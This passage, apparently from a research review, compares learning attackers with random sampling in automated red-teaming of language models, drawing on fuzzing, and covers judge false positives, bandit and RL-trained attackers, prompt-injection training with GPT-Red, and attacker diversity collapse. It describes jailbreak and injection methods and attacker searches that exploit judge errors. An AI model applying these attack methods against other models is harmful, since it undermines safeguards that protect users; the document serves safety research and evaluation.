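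In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether six judges gave the same verdict on an answer after it was translated into other languages. On advice and automated decisions in areas such as finance, one judge's safety verdicts agreed 98.7 percent of the time, but mostly because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict. It scored only 0.09 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All five judges that could be scored on this scale for both advice and violence were more consistent about violence. A reward from such a judge is therefore least reliable where the harm is subtle.

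### Why a search collects the judge's mistakes

Random sampling picks up a judge's mistakes at their average rate, while a search that maximises the judge's score concentrates on the prompts where mistakes are most frequent. Suppose one style of prompt produces a truly bad answer once in 1,000 tries, and another produces harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags once in 20. A bandit algorithm rewarded by the judge gets 50 times as much reward per try from the second style, so it soon tries little else. Its attack success rate rises to about 5 percent, but it finds fewer real failures.

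Repeated sampling also inflates the results, even without learning. Many evaluations count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers at random, it has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one out of 100.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest human check of this problem among these studies. The team ran five attacks on four open models and had people rate 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. The raters considered only 1,437 of them (22 percent) harmful. (The paper gives the same counts but swaps the percentages.) One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 tries per request with small random changes. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the team corrected each rate for false flags and the lowest afterward.

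The team then tested four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers from this collection. On average, they did only slightly better than chance. This result may not hold for answers in general, because the first judge had already flagged every answer in the collection, which removed the obvious refusals. But a red-teaming search also returns flagged answers, and the result suggests that a second judge would be little help in sorting them.

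If two judges made mistakes independently, using both would remove most false flags. In the example with 100,000 answers, a second judge of the same quality would wrongly flag only about 10 of the 999 harmless answers that the first had flagged, so about 91 percent of the answers flagged by both would be harmful. But real judges share many of their mistakes. One judge in the study was right on 54 percent of all answers, but on only 17 percent of those that the other three all got wrong.

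The evidence that learning makes the problem worse is less direct. One of the five attacks uses a judge's score to improve its prompts. As the attacks progressed, human raters did not find the answers more harmful, but the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either. The experiment therefore shows that optimisation failed to produce more harmful answers, but not that the search steadily raised its score by fooling the judge.

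A tester can make the judge stricter. *RASET* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 150 answers and found that some counted garbled or useless text as a successful attack. The strictest version of its own judge produced no false positives but missed harmful answers that lacked full detail. A stricter threshold also makes the reward sparser for a search that learns from the judge. Padmakumar and colleagues instead train their attacker model on one judge's verdicts and use separate detectors to score its attacks on goals it has not seen in training. Exploiting the training judge's particular mistakes therefore does not improve the attacker's score in that test.

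### Coverage as a proxy for bugs

Most fuzzers avoid sparse rewards by using coverage, and Böhme and colleagues tested how well coverage indicates the number of bugs found. They ran ten fuzzers 20 times each on the 24 programs, for 23 hours per run. The correlation between coverage and the number of bugs found was 0.91 for the average program. But the fuzzers' rankings by coverage and by bugs found had a correlation of only 0.50. Where two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with more coverage found fewer bugs on about 11 percent of programs.

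The first correlation is so high partly because it includes measurements from different moments in the same runs. Coverage and bug counts both rise during a run, whichever fuzzer is better. The rankings compare fuzzers at the same moment, which is a harder test. Coverage can also mislead because reaching faulty code often doesn't trigger the fault, since the program may also have to be in a particular state. Böhme and colleagues still consider coverage an excellent objective for a fuzzer.

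Madadi, Lee and colleagues (*In Bugs We Trust?*, 2026) found that some of the disagreement comes from the bug counts. They split a set of test programs into two random halves, ranked the same fuzzers on each half and calculated how well the rankings agreed. They repeated this for thousands of splits, using the earlier FuzzBench data and new runs on Magma, the benchmark of known bugs.

| Rankings compared | FuzzBench | Magma |
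|---|---|---|
| Coverage on one half, coverage on the other | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs on one half, bugs on the other | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage on one half, bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage predicted how fuzzers would rank by bugs found on other programs better than bug counts did. When each half contained only one program, the two bug rankings barely agreed (0.07). A fuzzer's lead in bugs on a few programs is therefore weak evidence that it will lead on others.

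Under standard assumptions about measurement error, no measure can be expected to correlate with a ranking of reliability 0.37 above the square root of 0.37, about 0.61. Coverage already reaches that limit on FuzzBench. On Magma, the limit is about 0.78 and coverage falls well short of it, so coverage seems to miss part of what makes a fuzzer good at finding bugs on that benchmark.

### Looking for coverage inside a language model

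Code coverage can't guide red-teaming, because nearly every prompt runs the same code. Researchers have instead tried to measure which parts of a model's internal activity a set of tests has reached. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this and several related measures on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2. At a low threshold, 5,000 ordinary inputs had already activated every neuron they measured in BERT, so coverage could not rise further. At higher thresholds it could, but new coverage had little to do with errors. Adding inputs with small changes, such as misspelled words, raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more on average when the changes made the model give a wrong answer than when they left the answer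 correct. Using coverage to guide the changes increased errors by 4.56 percent according to the paper's abstract and 3.35 percent according to its introduction.

These errors were mostly misclassifications caused by altered text, not harmful answers. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests directly in *RACC* and found a similar problem. Adding harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones raised the average of five neuron measures by 22 percent on one benchmark and 43 percent on another. A search rewarded for neuron coverage could therefore increase its reward substantially by switching to harmless topics.

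RACC tries to count only activity related to safety. It first runs 100 harmful prompts through the model and records the activity in its middle layers. A statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions in which this activity varies most. For a new prompt *x*, the score in direction *j* is

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the model's internal activity, μ is its average over the 100 prompts, and vⱼ is the direction. RACC's coverage measures count how many directions, or combinations of them, a set of prompts activates strongly. Adding harmless prompts raised the average of these measures by less than 3 percent on either benchmark. Adding successful attacks raised it by about 18 percent on one benchmark, compared with 11 percent for the same number of other harmful prompts. On the other benchmark the gap was smaller, at about 8 percent against 6.

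RACC is a more plausible substitute for code coverage than neuron counts, but it depends on the 100 prompts it starts with. When Wei and colleagues tested prompts from categories of harm missing from that set, one group of measures fell by about a third. AFL's coverage feedback requires no examples of bugs, so it can lead to kinds of bugs that nobody expected, whereas RACC gives the most credit for kinds of harm that its users already know about. RACC also needs access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

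*Less is Enough* (2026) measures coverage with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into many features. The paper uses this measure to make generated data more varied, so it doesn't show whether such features would help a search find failures.

A judge's score can itself serve as a proxy reward if it gives partial credit. On a scale from 0 to 10, an answer that gives in slightly can score 3, and the search can build on that prompt, much as AFL progressed through the JPEG header. But when Wan and colleagues used a judge with this scale, its scores clustered at 0 and 10, so there were few intermediate steps to reward.

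### What each test costs

In *FuzzerGym*, Drozd and Wagner (2018) recorded about 112,000 tests a second on the image library libpng over 400 seconds. The average over a full day is often closer to 10,000 a second, which is still nearly a billion tests. Their neural network took milliseconds to choose a mutation, while the program took microseconds to run. If a fuzzer waited one millisecond for the network before every 10-microsecond test, it would run about a hundredth as many tests, and its hit rate would have to rise about 100-fold to compensate. Drozd and Wagner therefore let the fuzzer keep running while the network chooses.

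A red-teaming test is slow even without learning, because one model writes the prompt, another answers it and a third may judge the answer. If each of these three steps takes one second and learning adds 0.3 seconds per test, throughput falls by about 9 percent, and guided search needs a 10 percent higher hit rate to break even. This small relative slowdown is a large advantage for guided search.

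But slow tests also give the search less to learn from. Three-second tests run one after another produce 28,800 results a day, about 30,000 times fewer than a fuzzer running 10,000 tests a second. Testers can run many models in parallel, but they must pay for every answer. If one answer in 100 is bad, a day's tests will find about 288 bad answers. If one in a million is bad, they will most likely find none, and the search will have no more information than random sampling. The low overhead of guidance is therefore most useful when failures are fairly common, or when a good proxy reward leads the search towards rare ones.

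### What "random" means for prompts

Random bytes would make a poor baseline for red-teaming, because they are almost never a meaningful request. Padmakumar and colleagues instead have a large language model write specific examples of each unwanted behaviour and ways to disguise a request for it. They combine these into detailed instructions for the attacker model, and use 36,220 sets of them for training. Their baseline is an untrained attacker given the same kind of instructions. They mention that an attacker could start from random noise or no instructions, but consider the results too hard to predict or control.

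A "random" prompt of this kind is more like a valid seed file than like random bytes. On GNU patch, feedback helped AFL much less in the experiment that used a valid seed file and simpler mutations. A language model also accepts any text, so it has no equivalent of the JPEG header check. Both differences leave guided search less room to improve on random prompts.

Reward-driven search may help more with failures that need unusual wording. An attacker model may stick to typical prompts, much as Eom and colleagues' language models seemed to stick to typical JavaScript. Ordinary sampling would then very rarely trigger a failure that requires strange text. A search that learned to write such text could raise the hit rate a great deal, provided it received some reward along the way.

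The hit rate of random sampling depends heavily on the instructions given to the attacker model. The same target might fail on one prompt in 20 when the attacker has detailed instructions and one in 10,000 when it has vague ones. If a learning attacker starts with better instructions than the random sampler, it can find failures at a much higher rate without having learned anything useful.

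## Does learning from results beat random sampling in red-teaming language models?

Attackers that learn from earlier results usually beat random sampling when both run the same number of tests. In the experiments below, their lead in attack success rate ranges from about 10 percent to more than tenfold. But the lead is often much smaller when only distinct requests count, and several of the experiments don't count training toward the budget. None of the experiments shows how well these attackers find failures as rare as one in 10,000. Nearly all rely on automated judges, so some of the recorded successes are mistakes.

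### The first learning attackers

In 2022, Perez and colleagues built three attackers that learned from the half-million questions plain sampling had produced. They gave one attacker five of those questions each time it wrote a new one, favouring questions that had drawn offensive replies. This raised the failure rate above the 3.7 percent of plain sampling and kept the questions about as varied. For another, they trained the question-writing model further on the questions that had worked, which gave a similar failure rate but less variety.

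The most successful attacker was this trained model after further training with reinforcement learning, which included a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. With the weakest penalty, over 40 percent of the chatbot's replies were offensive, more than ten times the rate of plain sampling, but 78 percent of the questions contained the same word. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied as those written by paid human testers, and about as likely to draw an offensive reply.

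All of this learning depended on failures that random sampling had already found. If the chatbot had failed only once in a million questions, half a million samples would have had a 61 percent chance of containing no failures. The trained attacker would then have had no examples to learn from, and reinforcement learning would have needed a different starting point.

### A bandit against random choice

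*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the question directly, because its learning and random attackers draw on the same material. Each test begins with an instruction to the attacker model that combines a harmful request with one or more tactics for presenting it. A public collection supplies 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics. The main experiment used one tactic per instruction, which allows about 670 million combinations. Using two allows over 8 trillion.

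The random attacker picks a combination at random. The learning attacker draws 500 combinations at random and uses a bandit algorithm to choose one. A small neural network estimates how likely each combination is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The bandit uses these estimates to choose by Thompson sampling, as T-Scheduler does for fuzzing. The judge's verdict then updates the network. Because the network's input is a numerical summary of what the texts mean, a success with one request also raises the estimates for similar requests. The bandit never reuses a combination that has worked, so it can't increase its score by repeating itself.

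Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 tests per target with each attacker. They tried a cautious setting, which explores widely, and an aggressive one, which returns more often to whatever has worked. The table gives the attack success rates, with the ratio to random choice in brackets.

| Target | Random choice | Cautious bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 36% (1.4) | 57% (2.3) |
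| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 25% (1.3) | 56% (3.0) |
| Llama-3-70B | 9% | 16% (1.8) | 45% (5.1) |

These figures include the early tests, when the bandit had learned little. Runs took about 10 to 12 hours with or without the bandit, so the time per test hardly changed. The bandit needed its own graphics processor, which raised the total from six to seven for Mistral and from nine to ten for the Llama models. It therefore had to raise the hit rate by 17 percent on Mistral and 11 percent on the Llama models to produce as many hits per hour of graphics-processor time as runs without it. The smallest gain was 35 percent, well above both thresholds.

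The picture changes if we count the different requests among the successful tests.

| Target | Random choice | Cautious bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |
| Llama-3-70B | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |

On Mistral-7B, the aggressive bandit had more than twice as many successes as random choice but covered only 9 percent more requests. The cautious bandit had far fewer successes than the aggressive one but covered 25 percent more requests than random choice. Its successful prompts were also about as varied as those of random choice, while the aggressive bandit's were more alike. The cautious setting is therefore better for finding out which requests a model will fail on, even though its attack success rate is much lower.

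The aggressive bandit used the widest range of tactics, with 4,068 on Mistral-7B compared with 2,293 for random choice. Its extra successes are new failures if a second way of presenting the same request counts as a separate failure. When Zymet and colleagues put three tactics into each instruction, an aggressive bandit also covered more requests than random choice, by 53 percent on Mistral-7B and 59 percent on Llama-3.3-70B. It had just over twice as many successes as random choice on each model.

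### The case for repeated sampling

Random sampling becomes much more effective when a tester can make many attempts at the same request. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each random attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 120 attempts have a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated sampling requires no training and has few settings to get wrong, and all the attempts can run at the same time. A learning attacker that makes 120 attempts should therefore be compared with 120 random attempts, not just one.

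*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from results with random sampling on 200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. It uses three kinds of attacker against each of four targets, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On average, a single attempt succeeded on 8.5 percent of the requests, and at least one of 120 independent attempts succeeded on 55.9 percent. If every request had the same 8.5 percent chance, 120 attempts would have succeeded on nearly all of them. Many requests must therefore have had a far smaller chance, just as some bugs are much harder to trigger than others.

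Their learning attacker also makes 120 attempts, but in small rounds. After each round, it adjusts a small set of added weights to make the highest-scoring attempts more likely. It starts afresh for each request. It succeeded on 72.4 percent of the requests and beat repeated sampling in all 12 combinations of target and attacker, by 9 to 23 percentage points. Another judge, not used in the learning, ranked the methods in the same order.

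In one of the 12 combinations, with Llama-3-8B as the target, Hu and colleagues also measured how many random attempts it would take to match learning. Learning succeeded on 66 percent of the requests and repeated sampling on 49 percent. Repeated sampling needed about 17 times as many attempts, or roughly 2,000 per request, to reach 66 percent. Each doubling of attempts therefore added only about four percentage points. Böhme and Falk found similar diminishing returns when they added machines to a fuzzing campaign. Hu and colleagues do not claim that the factor of 17 holds for other targets.

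The gain depended heavily on the method's details. On the same target, Hu and colleagues changed one part at a time, for instance by using a standard reinforcement learning formula or a different number of attempts per round. The success rate fell to between 46 and 56 percent, often no better than the 49 percent from repeated sampling. A tester could easily build a similar learning attacker that takes more work than repeated sampling and performs almost no better.

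### Feedback without training

An attacker can also use feedback without changing its weights, by reading its earlier attempts and the target's answers before it tries again. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, two established methods of this kind succeeded on only about 14 and 15 percent of the requests, compared with 55.9 percent for repeated sampling with the same 120 attempts. Neither method did much better than a single attempt.

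Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI found the opposite in *GPT-Red* (2026). They gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to a target from the GPT-5 series. The attacker succeeded more often when it made the queries one after another and saw each result than when it made them independently. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

The difference between the attackers may explain the conflict. Hu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model, while OpenAI used an internal model that could also write and run programs and receive scores from judges. A more capable model is probably better at working out what to change after a failed attempt. The tasks and targets differed too, so this is only a plausible explanation.

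The quality of the feedback also matters. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) kept the attacker the same and gave it a better-informed explanation of why each attempt had failed. The success rate rose from 57.3 to 63.2 percent. The paper did not test repeated random attempts for comparison.

### Does learning help most where failures are rarest?

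Zymet and colleagues' aggressive bandit raised the success rate 2.3-fold on the target that failed most often under random choice and 5.1-fold on the one that failed least often. This is some evidence, though weaker than it first appears, that learning helps most where failures are rarest, which would greatly help red-teaming.

One problem is that the aggressive setting explored less on the Llama models than on Mistral-7B. In a separate run that used the Llama setting on Mistral, about 78 percent of tests were succeeding by the end, so equal settings would probably have narrowed the gap between the targets. The two Llama models shared a setting, and the one with the lower failure rate had the larger gain, but that compares only two models.

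The cautious bandit used the same setting throughout, and its results show a weaker pattern. Its gain was largest on Llama-3-70B, the target with the fewest failures, but it was slightly smaller on Llama-3.3-70B than on Mistral-7B, where failures were most common.

Ratios also favour targets with low failure rates. A rate of 25 percent can at most quadruple, while a rate of 9 percent can rise elevenfold. The aggressive bandit's gains in percentage points were similar on all three targets, between 31 and 38. This table of results from Hu and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure matters. Its last column divides the net gain from learning by the share of requests on which repeated sampling had failed.

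| Target | Repeated sampling | With learning | Ratio | Share of the remaining requests gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.8% | 63.2% | 1.48 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 63.7% | 1.35 | 31% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 76.3% | 1.20 | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.2% | 86.3% | 1.23 | 54% |

Learning helped most on gpt-oss-20b when measured by the ratio, but most on GPT-4.1 mini when measured by the share of remaining requests. Random attempts had done worst on gpt-oss-20b and best on GPT-4.1 mini.

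OpenAI's experiment provides better support for the idea. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-Red, an attacker trained from it through extensive reinforcement learning. Both used the same tools to attack an OpenAI coding agent on ten tasks that GPT-Red had not seen in training. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. The experiment had only ten tasks, although each attacker had three runs. GPT-5.5 could also use what it learned from earlier attempts, so this was not a comparison with random sampling.

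None of these experiments involves failures that are rare by the standards of fuzzing. At a failure rate of 9 percent, 10,000 random tests find nearly 900 failures, which is plenty for a bandit to learn from. If the rate were one in 10,000, the same tests would find about one, and a bandit rewarded only for finding failures would have almost no feedback. The models that Zymet and colleagues tested also date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.6, a more recent model, failed in fewer than 4 percent of attempts in one of OpenAI's exercises, even with GPT-Red as the attacker.

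Researchers have some ways to cope with a sparse reward. Hu and colleagues gave partial credit for answers that partly met a request, because whole rounds on difficult requests would otherwise have earned no reward. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds other rewards so that the attacker can learn early in training, when successes are scarce.

A bandit can also learn on a target that fails often and then attack one that doesn't. Zymet and colleagues trained bandits on Mistral-7B and used them on Llama-3-70B without further learning. The cautious bandit succeeded 18 percent of the time and the aggressive one 25 percent, compared with 9 percent for random choice. The cautious bandit did slightly better than the one that had learned on Llama-3-70B itself, perhaps because it had already finished learning when the count began. This approach could help find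 rare failures if the two models share weaknesses, but none of these studies tried it on a target that almost never fails.

### Goals the attacker has not practised

A trained attacker would be more valuable if its skill carried over to new kinds of failure. To test whether it does, Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pursue a set of goals, each a kind of unwanted behaviour. They then compared it with the same model before training, which isolates the effect of training better than comparing two different models would.

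On new prompts for goals it had practised, the trained attacker succeeded 85 percent of the time, 2.5 times the untrained attacker's rate of 34 percent. On goals it had not practised, it succeeded 29 percent of the time, only 1.4 times the untrained attacker's 21 percent. For some of these unpractised goals, success peaked before the end of training, a sign that the attacker was becoming too specialised.

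Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a language model scored the practised goals, using criteria like those behind the training reward, while rule-based detectors scored the others. On some unfamiliar goals both attackers scored zero because the automatically written instructions no longer quite matched what the detector checked for. These zeros lower both averages but are not evidence about whether training helps.

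Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target, reached 38 percent on the unfamiliar goals. But Padmakumar and colleagues had chosen their main version by its results on familiar goals, so citing the 38 percent would mean choosing a version after seeing the final scores. Each version had only one training run, so it's also unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

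Training made the successful prompts slightly less varied on average. Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for prompts that differed from the untrained model's. In one set-up, this improved both variety and success on unfamiliar goals but made results slightly worse on familiar ones. In the set-up that had worked best without this reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded on either kind of goal.

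### How random is the random baseline?

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* compares five methods by the number of distinct, expert-validated failures each found in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with the same number of queries. Guided search found almost ten times as many as random testing, but random testing was a very weak baseline.

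| Method | Validated failures |
|---|---|
| Random generation | 5 |
| Human experts | 12 |
| Published templates | 18 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker | 23 |
| The paper's guided search | 47 |

The random method assembles prompts from sentence patterns and short word sequences, which is closer to mutating bytes than to sampling from a capable attacker model. The paper describes this method as a lower bound. The guided search starts from carefully chosen examples and uses a language model to write its prompts. Much of its lead could come from these advantages rather than from learning from results.

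A better test is to remove only the part of the search that uses feedback, which is evolutionary, like AFL's, rather than reinforcement learning. Without it, the search found 35 failures instead of 47, so the feedback raised the total by about a third. A second table in the paper gives 42 failures for what appears to be the same set-up without feedback, which would make the gain only 12 percent. Both gains are much smaller than the ninefold difference between 47 and 5.

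The search found 47 failures with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a limit of 2,000, and 52 with no limit. The unlimited search used about 4,700 prompts, if the paper's efficiency figure is in failures per hundred prompts. Doubling the number of prompts therefore added only about two failures. The guided search improved the total, but each new failure still took rapidly more prompts to find, as in coverage-guided fuzzing.

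### Counting the cost of training

If training takes *T* tests and raises the hit rate from *h₀* to *h₁*, the trained attacker catches up with an untrained one only after

n = T · h₀ / (h₁ − h₀)

further tests. This assumes that every test costs the same and that the training itself found nothing useful for the task at hand.

Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker practised on 36,220 instructions, writing five prompts for each in each of three passes, which makes about 540,000 tests. At the success rates measured on unfamiliar goals, the trained attacker would need another 1.3 million tests to find as many failures as the untrained one could have found in the same total number of tests, including those used for training. For practised goals, the same calculation gives about 360,000 more tests, but the true figure is lower because the training tests would have found many failures themselves.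 A developer who uses the attacker on many models can spread the training effort across them, but someone testing a single model once would do better to keep sampling.

The studies differ greatly in what they include in the budget.

| Study | Did the learning happen within the counted tests? | What the budget leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | No | Half a million earlier samples and all further training |
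| Zymet and colleagues | Yes | Runs to compare settings |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Computing for the weight updates, and experiments on the method's design |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | No | About 540,000 tests, or some 720 processor-hours |
| *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* | Yes | Collecting the starting examples and adjusting the detector |
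| Wallace and colleagues | No | Training on the scale of a commercial model's |

Zymet and colleagues therefore provide the best evidence that the benefit of learning can outweigh the attempts and computing it uses within a single campaign. The bandit has only about 2,200 adjustable numbers, so it learns from a few thousand results, and training it takes little computing compared with running the language models. Hu and colleagues also count the attempts used for learning and describe the extra computing as light, but they don't report how many random attempts the same computing would have allowed.

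### How developers use trained attackers

At the other extreme, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing as the company used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest published safety training run of its kind. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or other material that a model reads while working for someone else. It learned to attack several target models while they learned to resist it.

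A single round of testing could not justify this cost, but OpenAI also uses the attacks to train its models. Wallace and colleagues say that earlier versions of GPT-Red contributed to every production model since GPT-5.2, and that GPT-Red itself supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6. They also use GPT-Red to measure whether each new model is harder to attack than the last.

For this purpose, an attacker that keeps learning has an advantage that a one-off comparison doesn't show. As a model learns to resist a fixed attacker's typical prompts, fewer of them succeed and they become less useful for training. In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained models against fixed attackers, with and without access to feedback, and against one that learned alongside the model. The model trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

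Other companies describe more modest uses. Padmakumar and colleagues present NVIDIA's attacker as a complement to human testers and plan to study whether it helps those testers explore a wider range of behaviour. Zymet and colleagues, of the bank Capital One, designed their bandit for safety teams that test their own organisation's models. They suggest the aggressive setting for teams that want to quickly focus on a model's weak areas, and the cautious one for broader coverage.

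OpenAI does not treat GPT-Red, its trained attacker, as a replacement for people. GPT-Red succeeded more often than human participants had on a set of prompt injection scenarios from a public competition, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red does not cover.

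## What does an attacker trained to succeed stop finding?

An attacker rewarded only for success gradually stops trying approaches that work slightly less often than its best one, even if they expose real weaknesses. Its success rate can rise steeply while the number of different failures it finds hardly changes. Several groups have added a reward for variety, which usually makes the attacks more varied by the measure that the reward uses, but none of these measures is a direct count of weaknesses in the target.

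### An invented example

Suppose a model has ten types of failure, each with a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in a random test. A trained attacker succeeds in 40 percent of its tests, but 98 percent of the failures it finds are of one type. The remaining 2 percent are split equally among the other nine types. The table shows the average results after 1,000 tests.

| | Random sampling | Trained attacker |
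|---|---|---|
| All hits | 10 | 400 |
| Hits of the attacker's main type | 1 | 392 |
| Hits of the other nine types | 9 | 8 |
| Different types found | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Random sampling has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding each type at least once, so on average it finds 6.3 of the ten types. The trained attacker is almost certain to find its main type. It hits each of the other nine in only 0.089 percent of tests, which gives it a 59 percent chance of finding each one, so on average it also finds 6.3 types (1 + 9 × 0.59). If developers then repaired the main weakness and the attacker carried on unchanged, its hit rate would fall to 0.8 percent, below the 0.9 percent of random sampling.

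The result depends on how concentrated the hits are in one type. If the main type made up 90 percent of the hits, the trained attacker would find 9.9 types on average and clearly beat random sampling. At 99.5 percent, it would find only 2.8. Real searches can be concentrated enough to find fewer types than random testing. In the driving simulator, MDPFuzz caused more crashes than random testing but only a third as many types.

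### Why success alone narrows the search

If one approach succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, an attacker that uses both equally earns an average reward of 0.55 per test, while one that uses only the better approach earns 0.6. The attacker therefore earns the most by abandoning the second approach completely. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) adds that such a reward doesn't favour prompts the attacker hasn't tried, so training reinforces the first few that work.

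Many recent attackers learn through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attacks on the same request. Each attack receives a score called its advantage:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *r* within the group. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 4 out of 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. A success gets the same advantage no matter how many attacks of its kind have succeeded before. An unusual approach that happens to fail becomes less likely, even if it would have worked on the next try.

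*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes an attacker that instead aims to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If two prompts succeed 60 and 50 percent of the time, the attacker would use them in about 55 and 45 percent of tests instead of dropping one. However, according to *DiveR-CT* (2024), such methods give the attacker no incentive to look for weaknesses it has not found yet.

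### Three training runs

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study, used GRPO to train an attacker and a defender together and reported that the attacks converged on a narrow set of framings. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced this result using a different defender, rewarding the attacker only for success, and defining reduced diversity in advance.

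The attacker was Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was the smaller Phi-4-mini. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, and its reward for each attack depended only on a judge's verdict. After every second attacker update, Tava trained the defender to refuse a sample of the successful attacks. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

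To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other behaviours after every update. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Attack diversity retention compares the distances between these lists with the distances before training:

retention = Σ d_b(after training) / Σ d_b(before training)

For each behaviour *b*, d_b is the average distance between all pairs of attacks on it. A retention of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before. Tava counted a run as less diverse if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for retention was below 0.75 and the attacks remained effective.

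| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention early in training | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.01 |
| Retention at the final check | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First attacks that succeeded, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attacks that succeeded, at the final check | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs met the definition at the end, but none did at the two earlier checks. In two runs, diversity rose before it fell. In run 1, it stayed above its starting level for eight updates, while the success rate climbed to about 40 percent. Someone running a shorter experiment might therefore have concluded that training made attacks more varied.

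Part of the later fall in diversity comes from the attacks growing longer, to about twice their original length in two runs. Longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. Among attacks of similar length, diversity fell by about 30 percent, rather than nearly 40.

Tava also had a program sort the successful attacks into seven families. Successes rose tenfold, from 541 in the first three updates to 5,616 in the last three, over the same number of attempts. Attacks that present a request as hypothetical grew from 14 to 63 percent of successes. Requests for a change of format fell from 53 to 16 percent, but their number roughly tripled, from about 290 to 880. Only claims of authority, which had produced about four successes, almost disappeared. By this coarse count, the attacker concentrated on one family but still found most of the others.

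The evidence covers only one pair of models and one automated judge. The 26 behaviours were a development set, and Tava never scored the separate test sets. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing that retention had fallen below 0.75 in every run, so the final intervals can understate the uncertainty. No run rewarded diversity, so the experiment can't show whether such a reward would have prevented the narrowing.

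### How a small advantage takes over

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) ran three versions of the training once each to look for the cause.

| Version | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates | Share of attacks that succeeded after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender learns too | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Defender never changes | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
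| Defender learns too, attacker's learning rate halved | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

A defender that kept learning delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. Halving the attacker's learning rate preserved more diversity, but the attacker also succeeded less often.

Late in the first version, 83 to 88 percent of the attacks in each update began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for attacks with other openings. The attacker had largely stopped using alternatives that still worked about half the time, in favor of an opening that succeeded ten percentage points more often.

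From the first update onward, successful attacks were also less varied than the attacks as a whole. Tava considers rewarding only success the most likely cause of the narrowing, but did not test this by changing the reward. The common opening may also have succeeded more often partly because the attacker had practised it more. Each version was run only once, so chance also affects the comparison between them. The first two versions had identical settings until the defender's first update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 by then.

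### Rewarding new wording

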